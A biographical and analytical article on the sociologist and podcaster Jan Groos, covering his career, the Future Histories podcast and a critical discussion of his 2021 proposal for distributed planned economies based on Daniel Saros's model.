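# Jan Groos: researcher and host of the Future Histories podcast

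## From art school in Vienna to research on digital societies

Jan Groos is a German-speaking sociologist who trained as an artist in Vienna. He makes the interview podcast Future Histories and writes about how a society could run its economy without leaving the main decisions to markets. He also founded the organisation Future Histories LAB and co-edited the anthology *Creative Construction* (2025). The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a research institute in Berlin, lists him as an associated researcher. In its profile *Jan Groos, Dr*, HIIG calls him an internationally recognised voice on democratic transformation and alternative futures, though it is describing one of its own researchers.

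Most of his writing concerns democratic economic planning, in which people decide collectively and democratically what an economy produces and how, rather than leaving this mainly to markets. In a market economy, a builder chooses between cheap flats and luxury ones according to what buyers will probably pay. Under democratic planning, people would set such priorities together, for instance through votes, councils or negotiated plans. Soviet planning was different because officials who answered to no free electorate set the targets.

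### Film and art in Vienna

Groos holds a diploma from the Academy of Fine Arts Vienna, but HIIG doesn't give the year. In *Jan Groos*, an undated author's note on the left-wing American website ZNetwork, he says he studied fine arts there.

By late 2017 Groos was working in film and performance. According to Globart Academy's *Jan Groos*, a short biography from about 2019, he was artistic director of episode 5 of The Future of Demonstration, in collaboration with the Viennese group RIAT. The Future of Demonstration is an art series by Sylvia Eckermann and Gerald Nestler. It reached its fifth season in autumn 2025 with an exhibition on democracy and "technocapitalist authoritarianism", according to the programme note for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *HOTHOUSE* (2025). Its makers want to undo the separation between art and theory. In the ISEA Archives' *Artists Statement*, they describe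 artists, activists and scientists collaborating on research, exhibitions and debate to collect and share stories and techniques of resistance.

The first season ran from 31 October to 11 November 2017 at Reaktor, a venue in Vienna's 17th district, according to TU Wien's *The Future of Demonstration 2017*. Its theme was *Vermögen*, German for both wealth and ability. In Reaktor's *The Future of Demonstration*, the organisers argue roughly that present-day capitalism turns scenarios about the future into reality, and that artists can respond with "counter-fiction", stories that lead somewhere else. The podcast Groos started two years later has a similar motto, to expand our idea of the future. But the programme was Eckermann and Nestler's, and there is no sign that Groos helped write its text.

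His episode was almost certainly the one in Reaktor's *PROOF-OF-BURN* (2017), a performance on 8 November with a seminar the next day. Reaktor doesn't number it, but episodes 1 and 2 took place on 31 October and 2 November, each with a seminar the next day, and at that pace the fifth would fall on 8 November. RIAT's involvement also fits, since its office handled some of the ticket sales.

In cryptocurrency, proof of burn is a procedure in which users destroy coins in a way that others can verify. The performance used the burning of money in a wider sense to explore what gives money its value, whether as banknotes, digital money or cryptocurrency. Through what the organisers called monetary-technological rituals and artistic interventions in finance, it was meant to show how forms of money relate to the labour and natural resources that every economy depends on. The organisers were challenging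 a claim then circulating about "decentralised autonomous organisations", economic bodies that run on a blockchain, which supposedly existed only on the internet, cut off from any actual production. In keeping with the theme, visitors could pay for some of the tickets in a unit called DARC-Presence, at 90 units instead of 12 euros at the door.

Reaktor lists Groos among a dozen contributors and credits him with the film, the live broadcast and a trailer. It does not call him artistic director, so the Globart biography is the only source for that title. The evening was about money, trust and the coordination of an economy. Groos returned to economic coordination as a theorist in 2021.

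The other work in the Globart Academy biography is ENDZEIT (German for "end times"), described as a series for which he and Anna Groos were responsible. The biography gives no date, medium or subject. The series could have been film, given the rest of his work at the time, but that is a guess.

### Fellowships, Kiel and the doctorate

Groos launched Future Histories in May 2019, according to the Doxumentale festival's programme entry, *Future Histories*. He recorded an episode of the podcast during the Globart Academy that same year. The academy's biography of him must date from about then, because it describes his research fellowship at the Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society in Berlin, from the beginning of 2020, as upcoming. It lists his fields as film, art and research, in that order.

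The Weizenbaum Institute's *Fellowships* lists Groos among its former research fellows, which confirms that the fellowship took place. It gives no dates, so the announcement is the only source for the start in early 2020. The institute says its fellowship programmes began in January 2023. Either its list includes fellows from before then, which seems more likely, or Groos started later than planned.

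He has also held a fellowship at the Remarque Institute, New York University's centre for the study of Europe. The source is his HIIG profile, which gives no year, so it is unclear when in his career he held the fellowship.

Groos's longest university connection on record is with Kiel, in northern Germany. In his note for ZNetwork, he described himself as research staff at Kiel University's Centre for Sociological Theory, in a project he calls "Governing Algorithms". The DFG (Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft), Germany's main research funder, funds the project under the official English title *The Governing of the Algorithm*. The sociologist Robert Seyfert leads the project, which has run since 2022. The DFG's *Arbeitsbereich Soziologische Theorie* lists him as the applicant and still listed the grant as current in 2026.

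Researchers in this field have mostly studied how algorithms govern people. Seyfert's project also studies how people govern algorithms. It draws partly on the study of governmentality, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the reasoning and techniques people use to guide their own and others' conduct. People outside the state also govern in this sense, such as a manager who sets sales targets or a runner who keeps to a training plan. Scholars who use the term ask what a way of governing assumes about people and how it gets them to act.

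Kiel University's *Wissenschaftliche*r Mitarbeiter*in mit Zielrichtung Promotion* (2022), a job advertisement from October 2022, divides the work at Kiel into two halves. One half studies the political regulation of algorithms, with Kiel University's own implementation of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as its test case. The other studies how people imagine governing with algorithms. The advertised post, a three-year position for a doctoral student, belonged to the half on regulation. Groos wrote his thesis on sociotechnical imaginaries of algorithmic government, the shared pictures of the future that people attach to such technology, which matches the other half. The advertisement therefore doesn't show when he joined, and neither ZNetwork nor HIIG gives a starting date.

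Groos also took his doctorate in sociology at Kiel, in what HIIG calls the Department of Sociological Theory. The year is unclear. In a note for ZNetwork's readers, he wrote that he had "recently finished" the PhD and was working in the DFG project, so the note dates from 2022 or later. The biography accompanying his 2025 conference abstract, *Envisioning Alternative Governmentality*, lists him as "Dr." and as a lecturer at Kiel, though it misspells his surname as "Goos".

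The same biography describes *Creative Construction* as forthcoming. The e-book came out in February 2025, according to Schweitzer's *Creative Construction*, a bookseller's listing. If the biography was up to date when Groos or the organisers wrote it, he had the doctorate before that month. Kiel University's *Sociology*, a staff directory page from around early 2025, lists him without a title and several colleagues with "Dr.", but this is weak evidence against an earlier doctorate, because universities are often slow to update such pages and this one lists some staff without any degree. None of these sources gives the date of the doctorate, but Groos most likely finished it in 2025 at the latest, and probably not many years before.

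HIIG lists two more affiliations, again without dates. One is with the research focus digital_culture at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Germany's state distance-learning university. The other is with the Critical Data Lab at the University of Oldenburg. Oldenburg shares the lab with Berlin's Humboldt University, according to the author's note in *Kybernetik und Kritik* (2026) by Nosthoff, the lab's co-director.

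### HIIG in Berlin

On 13 October 2025 HIIG advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to lead a new research focus, Democratic Change and Knowledge. Its researchers study what knowledge and science contribute to democratic self-government, particularly when people dispute the facts and trust in institutions is falling. The post was a senior one. According to HIIG's *Research Lead (m/f/d)* (2025), the holder would build a team, bring in outside funding and help run the institute, on a contract until September 2029 that HIIG could extend. Applicants needed a PhD.

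The advertisement does not mention Groos, but on 22 June 2026 HIIG's *Jan Groos, Dr* listed him in the role, as Head of Research for Democratic Change and Knowledge. If he was hired through the October 2025 call, he had held the post for at most eight months by then, and probably less, since appointments take time.

Groos's approach suited the brief, which asked for a strong interest in science communication. According to HIIG, he talks with a broad public both to share findings and to make the production of knowledge more democratic. The institute presents such public research as one response to the loss of trust in science. While at Kiel, Groos had already told ZNetwork's readers that he ran the podcast as part of his research. On 6 June 2026, he recorded an episode at HIIG in front of an audience during Berlin's annual night of open research institutes.

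On 30 June 2026, HIIG advertised the leadership of the research focus again. HIIG's *Research Lead (m/f/d)* (2026) offered a contract with the same end date, September 2029, with selection due to start on 24 August. By 3 August, the institute's profile of Groos listed him as an associated researcher. HIIG gives no reason for this change in his position in either the profile or the advertisement, which again does not mention him.

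The exact date is also unclear. Whoever edited the profile missed a sentence, which in August still described the research focus as "led by Jan". HIIG updates the page in pieces, so it may lag some way behind events. The change could have come in July, or earlier if the June page was already out of date.

The team list in HIIG's *Democratic Change and Knowledge* still included him as an associated researcher on 23 October 2026 and, in a newer version, on 2 December. Neither version listed a head of the research focus.

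## The Future Histories podcast

Groos opened Future Histories in 2019 by talking with Benjamin Seibel about political cybernetics. Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and organisations steer themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on or off in response to a room's temperature. Seibel ran a prototyping lab at the Technologiestiftung Berlin, a technology foundation. The show notes also name him as the author of *Cybernetic Government* (2016).

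That first episode most likely came out on Sunday 5 May 2019. The Doxumentale festival gives only the month, but *What we like*, a recommendations page that reproduces a list of the English episodes, dates the sixth episode to 14 July 2019. Groos publishes every two weeks, so the first would have appeared ten weeks earlier, on 5 May. At that rate, the 196th episode would fall on 25 October 2026, and a radio portal's listing shows 196 episodes up to and including the one from that date.

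The clearest statement of the podcast's purpose dates from 2026, seven years after it began, when the Future Histories LAB described the original goal as "expanding our idea of the future" through critical conversations. *Jan Groos starts the Future Histories Lab* (2026), from the International Network for Democratic Economic Planning (INDEP), reproduces the text. The LAB's topics include alternative political economies, democratic planning, political ecology and the philosophy of technology. In its view, people need all of them to renegotiate what kind of future they can imagine and want. Because this account is retrospective, it may give planning a larger place than it had at the start.

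According to a podcast directory, the first season had three themes: "Nach dem Menschen" (after the human), "Herrschaft 4.0" (rule 4.0) and "Homo Oeconomicus". The first covered posthumanism, which questions the special place that Western thought gives to human beings, and transhumanism, whose supporters want to improve humans with technology. "Herrschaft 4.0" adapts "Industrie 4.0", a German slogan for digitised manufacturing, to political power. Homo oeconomicus is the figure in economic theory who always calculates his own advantage.

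Groos assigned some episodes to more than one theme. In April 2020 he spoke with the sociologist Philipp Staab about companies that own the digital markets on which others trade, and he included both "Herrschaft 4.0" and "Homo Oeconomicus" in the episode's keywords. A month later he put an episode on degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of production in rich economies, under "Nach dem Menschen" and "Homo Oeconomicus".

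By the second season, planning and socialism had become central topics. Of the ten episodes from February to June 2023, at least seven dealt with alternatives to a market economy, including green socialism, a "world commune" and the socialisation of companies. The fourth season, which began on 29 March 2026 with an episode on the ecology of planning, also often discusses decline and catastrophe. Futures of Sustainability (2026), a research centre in Hamburg, announced on 2 August that Christine Hentschel had talked with Groos about how Europeans imagine catastrophe. According to the centre's account of the conversation, Europeans used to see catastrophe as a distant threat that activists and scientists warned about, but now see it as something close that they must prepare for.

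### Long conversations and long reading lists

A typical episode is a single conversation of about an hour and a half. The ten episodes from early 2023 ran from 66 to 115 minutes and averaged 92, and the four from September and October 2026 averaged about the same.

The length of the episodes seems deliberate, judging by a workshop on podcasting that Groos gave under the title "time and depth". In its undated announcement, *Future Histories Workshop*, Globart Academy argues that podcasters have the time other people believe they lack, and can use it to explore subjects in depth and take up fringe ones. It adds that podcasts are more popular than ever while people complain about shrinking attention spans. The wording may not be Groos's own, but the description closely fits his podcast.

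Groos publishes show notes with each episode, and they often resemble a course syllabus. The notes for two interviews with the economist Daniel Saros in the summer of 2020 group the literature on socialist calculation into "the Austrians", "the Socialists" and a "Debate 2.0", with links to free copies of several texts. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, the best-known opponents of economic planning, come first. The notes for the degrowth episode likewise include an attack on environmentalist "anti-humanists" by Leigh Phillips, who favours growth under socialist planning. Groos also made short videos explaining terms such as degrowth and accelerationism, the idea of speeding up technological development to get beyond capitalism.

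Someone updated the lists after the episodes came out. Notes to episodes from 2020 carry access dates from December 2021 and January 2022, and some early notes link to episodes from the following season. These updates make the lists more useful to readers but less reliable as evidence of what Groos had in mind when he published the episodes.

Future Histories is released under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA. Anyone may copy and adapt the recordings without asking, provided they credit the source, don't use the result commercially and release it under the same terms. In 2023 the notes also included a call for volunteers to help transcribe the German episodes.

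Listeners can support the podcast with regular contributions through Patreon. An appeal for contributions appears in the notes to the sixth episode, from July 2019, though Groos may have added it later. Some recordings came from work that an institution was already supporting, such as a panel he organised as a fellow of the Weizenbaum Institute.

### Nearly two hundred episodes

The episode numbers and dates fit three seasons of sixty episodes each and sixteen episodes of the fourth by 25 October 2026, a total of 196. My Podcast Data, a statistics site, listed 194 on 27 September, which is consistent with a new episode every two weeks. If Groos has kept to this schedule, he published episodes 197 and 198 in November, and the 200th is due on 20 December. The LAB counted more than 200 guests by August 2026. There are more guests than episodes, even though several guests returned, because some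 episodes are panels.

Groos manages the podcast's release schedule partly by saving recordings for later. A panel on socialisation and planning that he moderated in Berlin on 8 October 2022 came out on 11 June 2023. An interview with the economist Jeffrey Sachs from the 2019 Globart Academy came out in August 2020.

On the podcast app Castbox, Future Histories had 374 subscribers and 36,406 plays across 176 episodes, or about 200 plays per episode. Judging by the podcast's fortnightly schedule, these figures date from January 2026. The total audience must be larger, since most people use other apps, but the Castbox figures don't show by how much.

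Groos records episodes in front of an audience at irregular intervals as Future Histories LIVE. One came about in 2020, when Mattia Paganelli invited him to give a guest lecture at Goldsmiths in London. According to Future Histories (2020), Groos proposed a short talk on podcasting followed by a live interview with the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, and students from a computational arts seminar took part. At a workshop on political cybernetics in Vienna in December 2022, he interviewed the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy about algorithmic governmentality, her term for governing people through the automated analysis of their data.

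In the most recent LIVE episode, held at HIIG on 6 June 2026, the political scientist Veith Selk spoke about the end of liberal democracy. Groos released the episode on 27 September. Selk had criticised democratic theory in his 2023 book *Demokratiedämmerung* (roughly "twilight of democracy").

### The English feed

About one episode in four is in English. A separate feed, Future Histories International, carries only these episodes, for listeners who don't know German. *What we like* reproduces a text, apparently the podcast's own, in which the makers explain that they set up the feed and a website because English episodes appeared only occasionally among the German ones.

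The feed existed by about late August 2022. The list in *What we like* ends with an episode from 21 August 2022, in which the media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford discussed "biocommunism", and show notes from around that time direct listeners to the feed. The feed may be somewhat older, since the keyword "FutureHistoriesInternational" appears in the notes to several 2020 episodes, but Groos could have added it when he revised the notes in the winter of 2021–22.

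The list contains 19 English episodes, out of 87 in total by that date. A later listing of the English feed, *Future Histories International*, has 47 and ends with the second of two conversations with the economic historian Aaron Benanav, from November 2025. By then the podcast had about 171 episodes, so the English share had risen from just over a fifth of the first 87 to a third of those that followed. The change brought in guests from well outside German-speaking universities. In April 2026, for example, Groos published a conversation with the Brazilian philosopher Rodrigo Nunes about political organisation. The English feed had only 20 subscribers and 208 plays on Castbox, though English-speaking listeners can also use the main feed.

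### Cybernetics, algorithms and AI

Digital technology has been a subject since the first episode, and Groos usually approaches it as a question about power. His view is clearest in the notes to "Dime & Punishment", a panel he organised and moderated in February 2020 and published in May. The panel covered cryptoeconomics, a method for designing computer networks that no single party controls. The designers combine computer science with rewards and penalties, so that participants do better by following the rules than by cheating. On some blockchains, for instance, participants put down a deposit and lose part of it if they approve false entries.

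In his text for Future Histories, Groos accepts that almost all existing blockchains use cryptoeconomics for their security. He then turns to people who want to design social interactions and institutions in the same way, where network security is not at issue. The panel was to discuss critically how cryptoeconomics was growing into an "art of government", in Foucault's phrase. Presumably the concern is that an engineer protecting a ledger can reasonably treat every participant as a possible cheat who responds only to money, but a town or a school run on that assumption would have little use for persuasion, loyalty or debate.

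One panellist, Jaya Klara Brekke, was a researcher at Durham University who had written her dissertation on the politics of blockchains. Another, Seibel, had written on cybernetics and government. The third, Martin Köppelmann, was co-founder and head of the blockchain company Gnosis and had started a project to pay a basic income in digital money. The notes introduce all three but do not record what they argued, so the critical framing can be attributed only to Groos.

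The 19 March 2023 episode with Max Grünberg starts from the question of how algorithmic technologies can be used for democratic planning, according to the summary on Future Histories. Grünberg discussed the possibilities and dangers of the "planning demon". The name probably alludes to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the position of every particle and can therefore calculate the future. A planning algorithm would need comparable knowledge about production and what people want, and whoever held that knowledge would have considerable power over people.

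Four weeks later Groos discussed one of Hayek's main arguments for markets with the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. Hayek held that competition is a procedure for discovery, because nobody knows in advance which product people will want or how to make it most cheaply, and rival firms find out by trying. The podcast's question was which other mechanisms of discovery there could be "if we do not want to rely on market competition". Morozov answered that there are many, that they are better than competition, and that people should nurture them and use them on a larger scale.

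Morozov makes the claim of superiority. Groos's question assumes only that one would like to do without competition, and leaves open whether anything else works as well. But it directs the conversation towards alternatives. An economist who thinks Hayek was right would first want to ask whether there is any good reason to give up competition.

AI came up again on 11 October 2026, in an episode with Holly Jean Buck, an environmental researcher at the University at Buffalo, about fossil fuels, development and the part that new technologies could play in managing decline. The episode notes link to news from six days earlier about the stock-market flotation of the AI company Anthropic, and to a proposal for digital infrastructure that serves "people and the planet". They also recommend an older episode with the economist Cecilia Rikap on corporate power in the age of AI. These references mainly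 concern who owns AI and for what purpose, although it isn't clear from the notes whether Groos or Buck brought it up. The notes to these episodes contain no statement by Groos on AI risk, safety or regulation, but they consist mostly of links, and he may have spoken about these subjects on air.

### Podcasting as research

In the 2020 talk at Goldsmiths, Groos called podcasting a form of "extended research". The "Dime & Punishment" panel is a good example. He was studying how people imagine government by algorithm, and he brought together a critic of blockchains, a theorist of cybernetics and an entrepreneur to discuss it. The recording gave him research material that everyone else could also access.

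Other guests also had close ties to his academic work. Robert Seyfert, who leads the Kiel project, appeared in spring 2022. Christoph Sorg, who later became Groos's co-author, sat on the Berlin panel that October. In another episode, the sociologist Silke van Dyk discussed alternative governmentality.

According to HIIG, Groos aims to make the production of knowledge more democratic. This is a demanding aim because listeners would need some influence on the questions or on what counts as an answer. A radio lecture, for example, makes knowledge available, but the lecturer alone decides what is worth knowing.

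Listeners can write to Groos, and he has invited them to discuss episodes on Twitter, Reddit and later Mastodon. Volunteers can transcribe episodes, and the audience at Goldsmiths joined in the discussion. But nearly all of this happens after Groos has picked the guest and prepared the questions, and the show notes don't mention any way for listeners to choose either. The podcast is therefore closer to a very open seminar led by one person than to one run democratically.

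Groos also has clear sympathies. In a summary from April 2023, Future Histories credits the political theorist Samia Mohammed with filling "crucial gaps" in thinking beyond the market. Most guests are academics, and most of those who discuss the economy are critics of capitalism. They disagree, often sharply, about growth, the state and how much to plan. Defenders of markets are much rarer as guests than on the reading lists. Sachs and Köppelmann are partial exceptions, since neither belongs to the socialist planning debate, but the podcast doesn't feature a follower of Hayek cross-examining a planner.

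One advantage of a single host is that Groos remembers what earlier guests said and can put it to later ones, which a changing team of presenters would find difficult. In the notes to the episode of 25 October 2026, on economic policy with Lukas Oberndorfer of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, he points to nine earlier episodes from all four seasons. Over seven years this has produced something like a continuous debate, in which guests in one season raise objections to proposals from the season before.

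It is doubtful that the podcast restores trust in science, since someone who will spend ninety minutes with a political theorist probably trusts scholars already. It could still help such listeners see how researchers argue and where they are unsure, which is a reasonable basis for trust. To show an effect on people who distrust science, Groos would need to know who listens and what they thought before, which download figures don't show.

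### The Future Histories LAB

Groos wants to use the LAB to move from conversation to practice. According to its own text, quoted by INDEP, the LAB plans research projects, workshops, publications and artistic formats that turn ideas from the podcast into collaborative work on "postcapitalist construction", meaning building institutions for an economy after capitalism. The podcast had already connected people from different disciplines and political circles, and the LAB is meant to give them shared projects. With the artistic formats, Groos also returns to the kind of work he did in Vienna.

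The LAB probably dates from 2026. On 17 September INDEP reported that Groos had started it "recently", and the LAB's text gives the number of podcast guests as of August. The show notes to the German episodes of 27 September and 25 October name the LAB as the podcast's producer. Its text uses the word "us" and invites collaborators but names no staff, so it is unclear whether the LAB employs anyone or is mainly a new name for Groos and the people who already work with him.

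## The 2021 proposal for distributed planned economies

Five years before he started the LAB, Groos published *Distributed Planned Economies in the Age of their Technical Feasibility* (2021) in the academic journal *Behemoth*. In it, he argues for a post-capitalist economy that relies on neither a central plan nor markets and leaves producers wide autonomy.

The article is a longer English version of a German book chapter, "Distribuierter Sozialismus – Ein Anfang" (distributed socialism, a beginning). Much of it concerns a model by the American economist Daniel Saros, whom Groos had interviewed for more than two and a half hours the year before. Future Histories (2020) released the first half of the interview on 28 June and the second, *Daniel E. Saros on Digital Socialism and the Abolition of Capital* (2020), on 12 July.

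Groos complains that critics of capitalism rarely say how they would do things instead, though he sees good reasons for their caution. A description of the future easily becomes a prescription, and people who grew up under capitalism may carry its habits into their designs for an alternative. He later raises this second worry about Saros.

### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century over whether an economy without markets for the means of production can allocate resources rationally. In Groos's account, the dispute began in 1919, when the socialist Otto Neurath, inspired by the war economies of the Balkan wars, proposed a centrally planned economy that would calculate in natural resources and serve people's needs directly.

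Ludwig von Mises replied a year later. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, he argued that if nobody buys or sells the means of production, they have no prices, so planners can't calculate with them. Suppose engineers can take a railway through a hill or around it. The tunnel needs more labour and explosives, while the detour needs more steel and land. Prices let the engineers compare the two routes as sums of money, and Mises thought that without them they would be "groping in the dark".

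The market socialists Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner and Fred Taylor agreed that planners need prices, but thought prices were possible under common ownership. A planning office would announce an estimated price for steel, raise it if factories wanted more steel than was available, and lower it if steel piled up.

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that no office could collect the information it needed. Knowledge about production is scattered among many people and changes all the time. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people can't easily put it into words, as when a mechanic hears that a machine is about to fail. Hayek thought prices worked because nobody had to oversee the whole economy. In 1967 Lange answered that the market was a calculating machine from before electronics, and that a computer could solve the equations within seconds.

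Groos thinks Hayek raised two problems, and that faster computers help with only one of them, the amount of data. The other is that an economy needs some decentralised way for people to keep feeding in what they know locally. Groos judges the newer proposals partly by whether they offer one.

His history of the debate is slightly oversimplified. In his account, Mises claimed that socialist calculation is logically impossible, and Hayek retreated to the claim that it is impossible in practice, which gave later socialists a chance to respond. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, treat both men's arguments as essentially about knowledge. They still think computers matter, because a program could produce some of the knowledge about costs that market prices now provide.

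### Against market socialism and the computed plan

In the article, Groos criticizes the market socialism of Lange and his colleagues for adopting the neoclassical view of the economy as a calculation problem, in which perfect information would balance supply and demand.

In a shorter German essay from the same year, Groos criticizes competition itself. He argues that if workers turned their firms into cooperatives, each firm would be democratic inside, but its members would still own it privately as a larger group of owners, and competition with other cooperatives would still force them to grow and accumulate. He also thinks it isn't enough for the state to own the factories while consumer goods stay on the market, because competition survives there too, and somebody still has to distribute machines and materials without giving orders from above. This is the better of the two arguments,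 though he doesn't address the question a market socialist would ask first, which is how far taxes or public investment could limit the competition.

Groos's example of central planning is Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell's *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). The book proposes combining radical democracy with a central production plan, using labour time as the unit of value and a consumer goods market to indicate demand. Planners would use an input-output table to record how much of each product goes into making every other product. They would then compute the best plan by linear programming, a method for finding the best result within fixed limits. Groos finds this deterministic. It assumes that everything essential about an economy fits into the table, and it treats feasibility as a question for computer scientists.

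The planners have a decent case on computing power. According to Dapprich and Greenwood, Cockshott projected in 2019 that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Doubling the number of products makes the standard method take roughly eight times as long, but Cockshott's own algorithm only a little more than twice as long. However, Cockshott and Dapprich have tested such methods only on small model economies, and Dapprich's plans stop at the level of whole sectors, so a bakery could not use them to plan for its own ovens.

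Cockshott and Cottrell's scheme is also less rigid than Groos makes it sound. Planners would raise the target for a product when shoppers paid more than it cost to make, and cut the target when they paid less. But this doesn't address his other complaint, that a centre computes the plan and everybody else has to carry it out.

Groos also discusses writers who point to the planning inside Walmart and Amazon, and others who imagine software agents drafting plans for people to decide on. He values them for showing that coordination without markets is possible, but he thinks their ideas, even combined, don't yet describe a whole economy.

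### How Saros's economy would work

Morozov had recommended Saros in 2019 as the most ambitious attempt at a decentralised alternative to central planning, while admitting "gaps and omissions". The P2P Foundation's *End of Capital and the Transition to Socialism* reproduces the passage. In his 2014 book *Information Technology and Socialist Construction*, Saros wanted to turn the needs of very many people into data that could guide the allocation of resources. Groos describes the mechanism roughly as follows.

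An online General Catalog lists all available goods and services. Each person puts the things they want into a "needs profile" and ranks them. Food and housing can go to the top automatically, so that enough resources flow to them. When the registration period ends, the rankings determine how many production points each producer gets. A council whose goods people rank highly receives more points, and so more means of production.

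The producers are workers' councils, in which every worker is an equal member. Each council decides how to use its points. The members are legally guardians of their workplace and can't sell it, even if all of them agree, which is the main difference from a cooperative. A council that wastes its points on something else will get bad reviews and probably lose orders in the next round. The catalogue can also include information on working conditions and ecological footprint, so people can consider more than price.

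Workers receive personal credits, which can't be transferred and expire when spent. Because customers' credits don't go to the council that made the product, a council can't make a profit or build up capital, however popular its products are. It also can't set its members' pay. Everyone who works gets a base income, which varies within narrow limits according to how popular the job is. People get bonuses for staying with a council for a long time, for consuming what they said they would, and for consuming little. They can make unplanned purchases, but these cost more.

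To account for natural limits, special "councils of scientists" draw up alternative ceilings, for instance on emissions, and the public votes to choose between them. The chosen ceiling fixes the total number of production points for the cycle.

This example of how a cycle might work uses invented numbers and an invented rule for counting ranks. One council makes bicycles and another makes garden benches. Mira and Jonas rank a bicycle first and a bench second, and Petra does the reverse. A first place counts as 2 and a second place as 1, so bicycles score 5 and benches score 4. The scientists have proposed ceilings of 900 and 720 points, and voters choose 720. The bicycle council gets five ninths of that, or 400 points, and the bench council gets the other 320.

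Then the bicycles turn out to have poor brakes, so in the next cycle Jonas puts the bench first. The scores swap, with benches getting 400 points and bicycles 320. The bicycle makers have less material, but nobody's pay has collapsed and the bench council's members haven't got rich.

Saros would run his economy in this form only at first. In a later phase, people would receive credits whether they worked or not. The catalogue would still coordinate production, but the bonuses and penalties would disappear. He thinks people need the first phase because they have no experience of living like this.

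### What Groos objects to

Groos doubts that the first phase could prepare people for the second. If people must work for the credits they live on, they are still doing something close to wage labour, and he fears they will learn the wrong habits. He contrasts this approach with that of commons theorists such as Simon Sutterlütti and Stefan Meretz, who want all work to be voluntary from the start. He doesn't say who would do unpleasant work, such as cleaning sewers, in the meantime.

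The bonuses also trouble him. He compares them with mechanism design, in which economists build institutions to produce chosen outcomes, and with nudging, in which they arrange people's choices so that most will pick the "right" one. In both, experts who supposedly know better steer people whose reasoning they don't trust. A bonus for sticking to one's shopping forecast is a fair example of this steering, since it rewards people for being predictable.

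Yet in the German essay, Groos writes that a planned economy built on pure altruism would be exhausting and short-lived, and that cooperation should usually be the better choice for each individual too. That is hard to arrange without some kind of incentive. Perhaps he would accept incentives if the people concerned had made the rules themselves, but he doesn't make that distinction.

He also thinks ranked lists work badly for education, health care and care work, which have their own logic, and for public goods, which are more than the sum of what individuals want. Patients can't rank care for a stroke they don't know they will have next year, and a city can need a flood barrier even if nobody lists one in a needs profile. Meretz (2026) similarly argues in *Das Problem der Vermittlung* that calculating in any common unit of account leaves out whatever people can't express in that unit. Groos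 leaves open where credits would help and where they would do damage, so it is unclear how much of the economy the catalogue would cover.

Saros also says little about privacy, although the catalogue would hold a ranked list of nearly everything a person wants. He does not address the power of the scientists who draft the options for the vote, or the faith in science behind giving them that job. According to Groos, Saros agreed with these concerns when they talked, and said the model was a proposal that could be adapted to address them.

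### Revolution as practice

Groos sees a problem of timing behind the bonuses. If the new economy arrives all at once, people will bring their old habits into it, and somebody will have to discipline them. Saros assumes a "species consciousness" but doesn't explain how people would develop it under present conditions.

Groos turns for an answer to the philosopher Eva von Redecker, who understands revolution as the slow spread of practices that people have already begun in the gaps of capitalist society. By the time such practices are normal, people have had years of training and don't need an economist to steer them. A housing cooperative or a community farm might be a place to start, though Groos doesn't give these examples.

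Groos doesn't think practice is enough either. If these projects grow, they will run into the coordination problems that Mises and Hayek described, and he thinks most people won't give up capitalism without at least a plausible outline of how to solve them. So he wants to draw on von Redecker's ideas for the transition and Saros's for large-scale coordination.

The commons theorists gave Groos some support in *The problem of mediation*, a 2026 reply. They accept that they hadn't made clear how commoning could lead to a stable mode of production for a whole society, and call their earlier account "rudimentary". The other half of his argument has less support. People who choose to join a cooperative are probably more willing to cooperate than average, and he offers no evidence that the habit would spread to those who never wanted to join.

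### Who decides which preferences count?

The writer Jasper Bernes argued in 2020 that no serious proposal gets rid of both the market and the sovereign decision of planners simply by registering what people want. There is "no avoiding a decision about which preferences to privilege". In the last pages of the article, Groos accepts this for central planning but not for Saros's proposal. He replies that the catalogue registers preferences directly and that the councils then produce without following a central plan.

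The reply only partly answers the objection. Groos shows that nobody has to dictate how the bicycle council builds bicycles, but Bernes was asking whose wishes come first, and in Saros's economy somebody has to settle that in the rules. In the example above, a first place counted twice as much as a second. If it counted five times as much, the same three people with the same wishes would give bicycles 440 points instead of 400, and benches 280 instead of 320. Someone also has to decide what counts as a basic need and which ceilings to put to the vote.

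Groos could have said that these are a few general rules, which people can debate in public and change, and so are very different from an office ruling on every product. He comes close to this in the German essay, where he writes that society must organise which means of production are available for what. But he would then have to concede to Bernes that the decision remains, and argue about how democratic it can be. Bernes made his own case on the podcast on 11 July 2021, in the episode *Jasper Bernes on Planning and Anarchy*, where he proposed an alternative he calls "Planarchy".

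### Scale and objectives

Groos also cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* lists what planners would have to know to compute the best plan. They would need complete and accurate knowledge of all resources and of every way to turn inputs into outputs, in categories narrow enough that everything within each one is interchangeable. Shalizi returns to the subject in *Planned Economies* (2021), a set of notes he last updated in 2025. He calls himself a market socialist and gives two main reasons for doubting planning. The first is that planning problems grow faster than the number of things to plan, so what works for one firm may not work for a country. The second, which is also a reason to doubt the comparison with Walmart, is that a firm can aim for profit, while people must agree politically on a goal for a whole economy.

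Groos answers that such criticism applies to central planning but not to Saros, who never claims that anyone could compute an optimal plan. This is right as far as it goes, because the catalogue can be useful without a perfect allocation, just as people can buy bread in an imperfect market.

Consumers rank finished goods such as bicycles, but hardly anyone ranks the steel tubes used to make them. Somebody has to calculate how many tubes the bicycles require, and how much steel and electricity the tubes require, which was the purpose of the input-output table. Alternatively, the councils could spend their points on one another's products. Steel would then have something like a price, which might answer Mises's objection, but it would be fair to ask whether this was a market under another name. Groos says only that prices of some sort remain as information, and doesn't explain how a council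 would compare steel with aluminium.

Saros replaces the single objective with rankings and a vote. This is a substantive answer to Shalizi, but Bernes would point out that people still have to agree on how to count the rankings.

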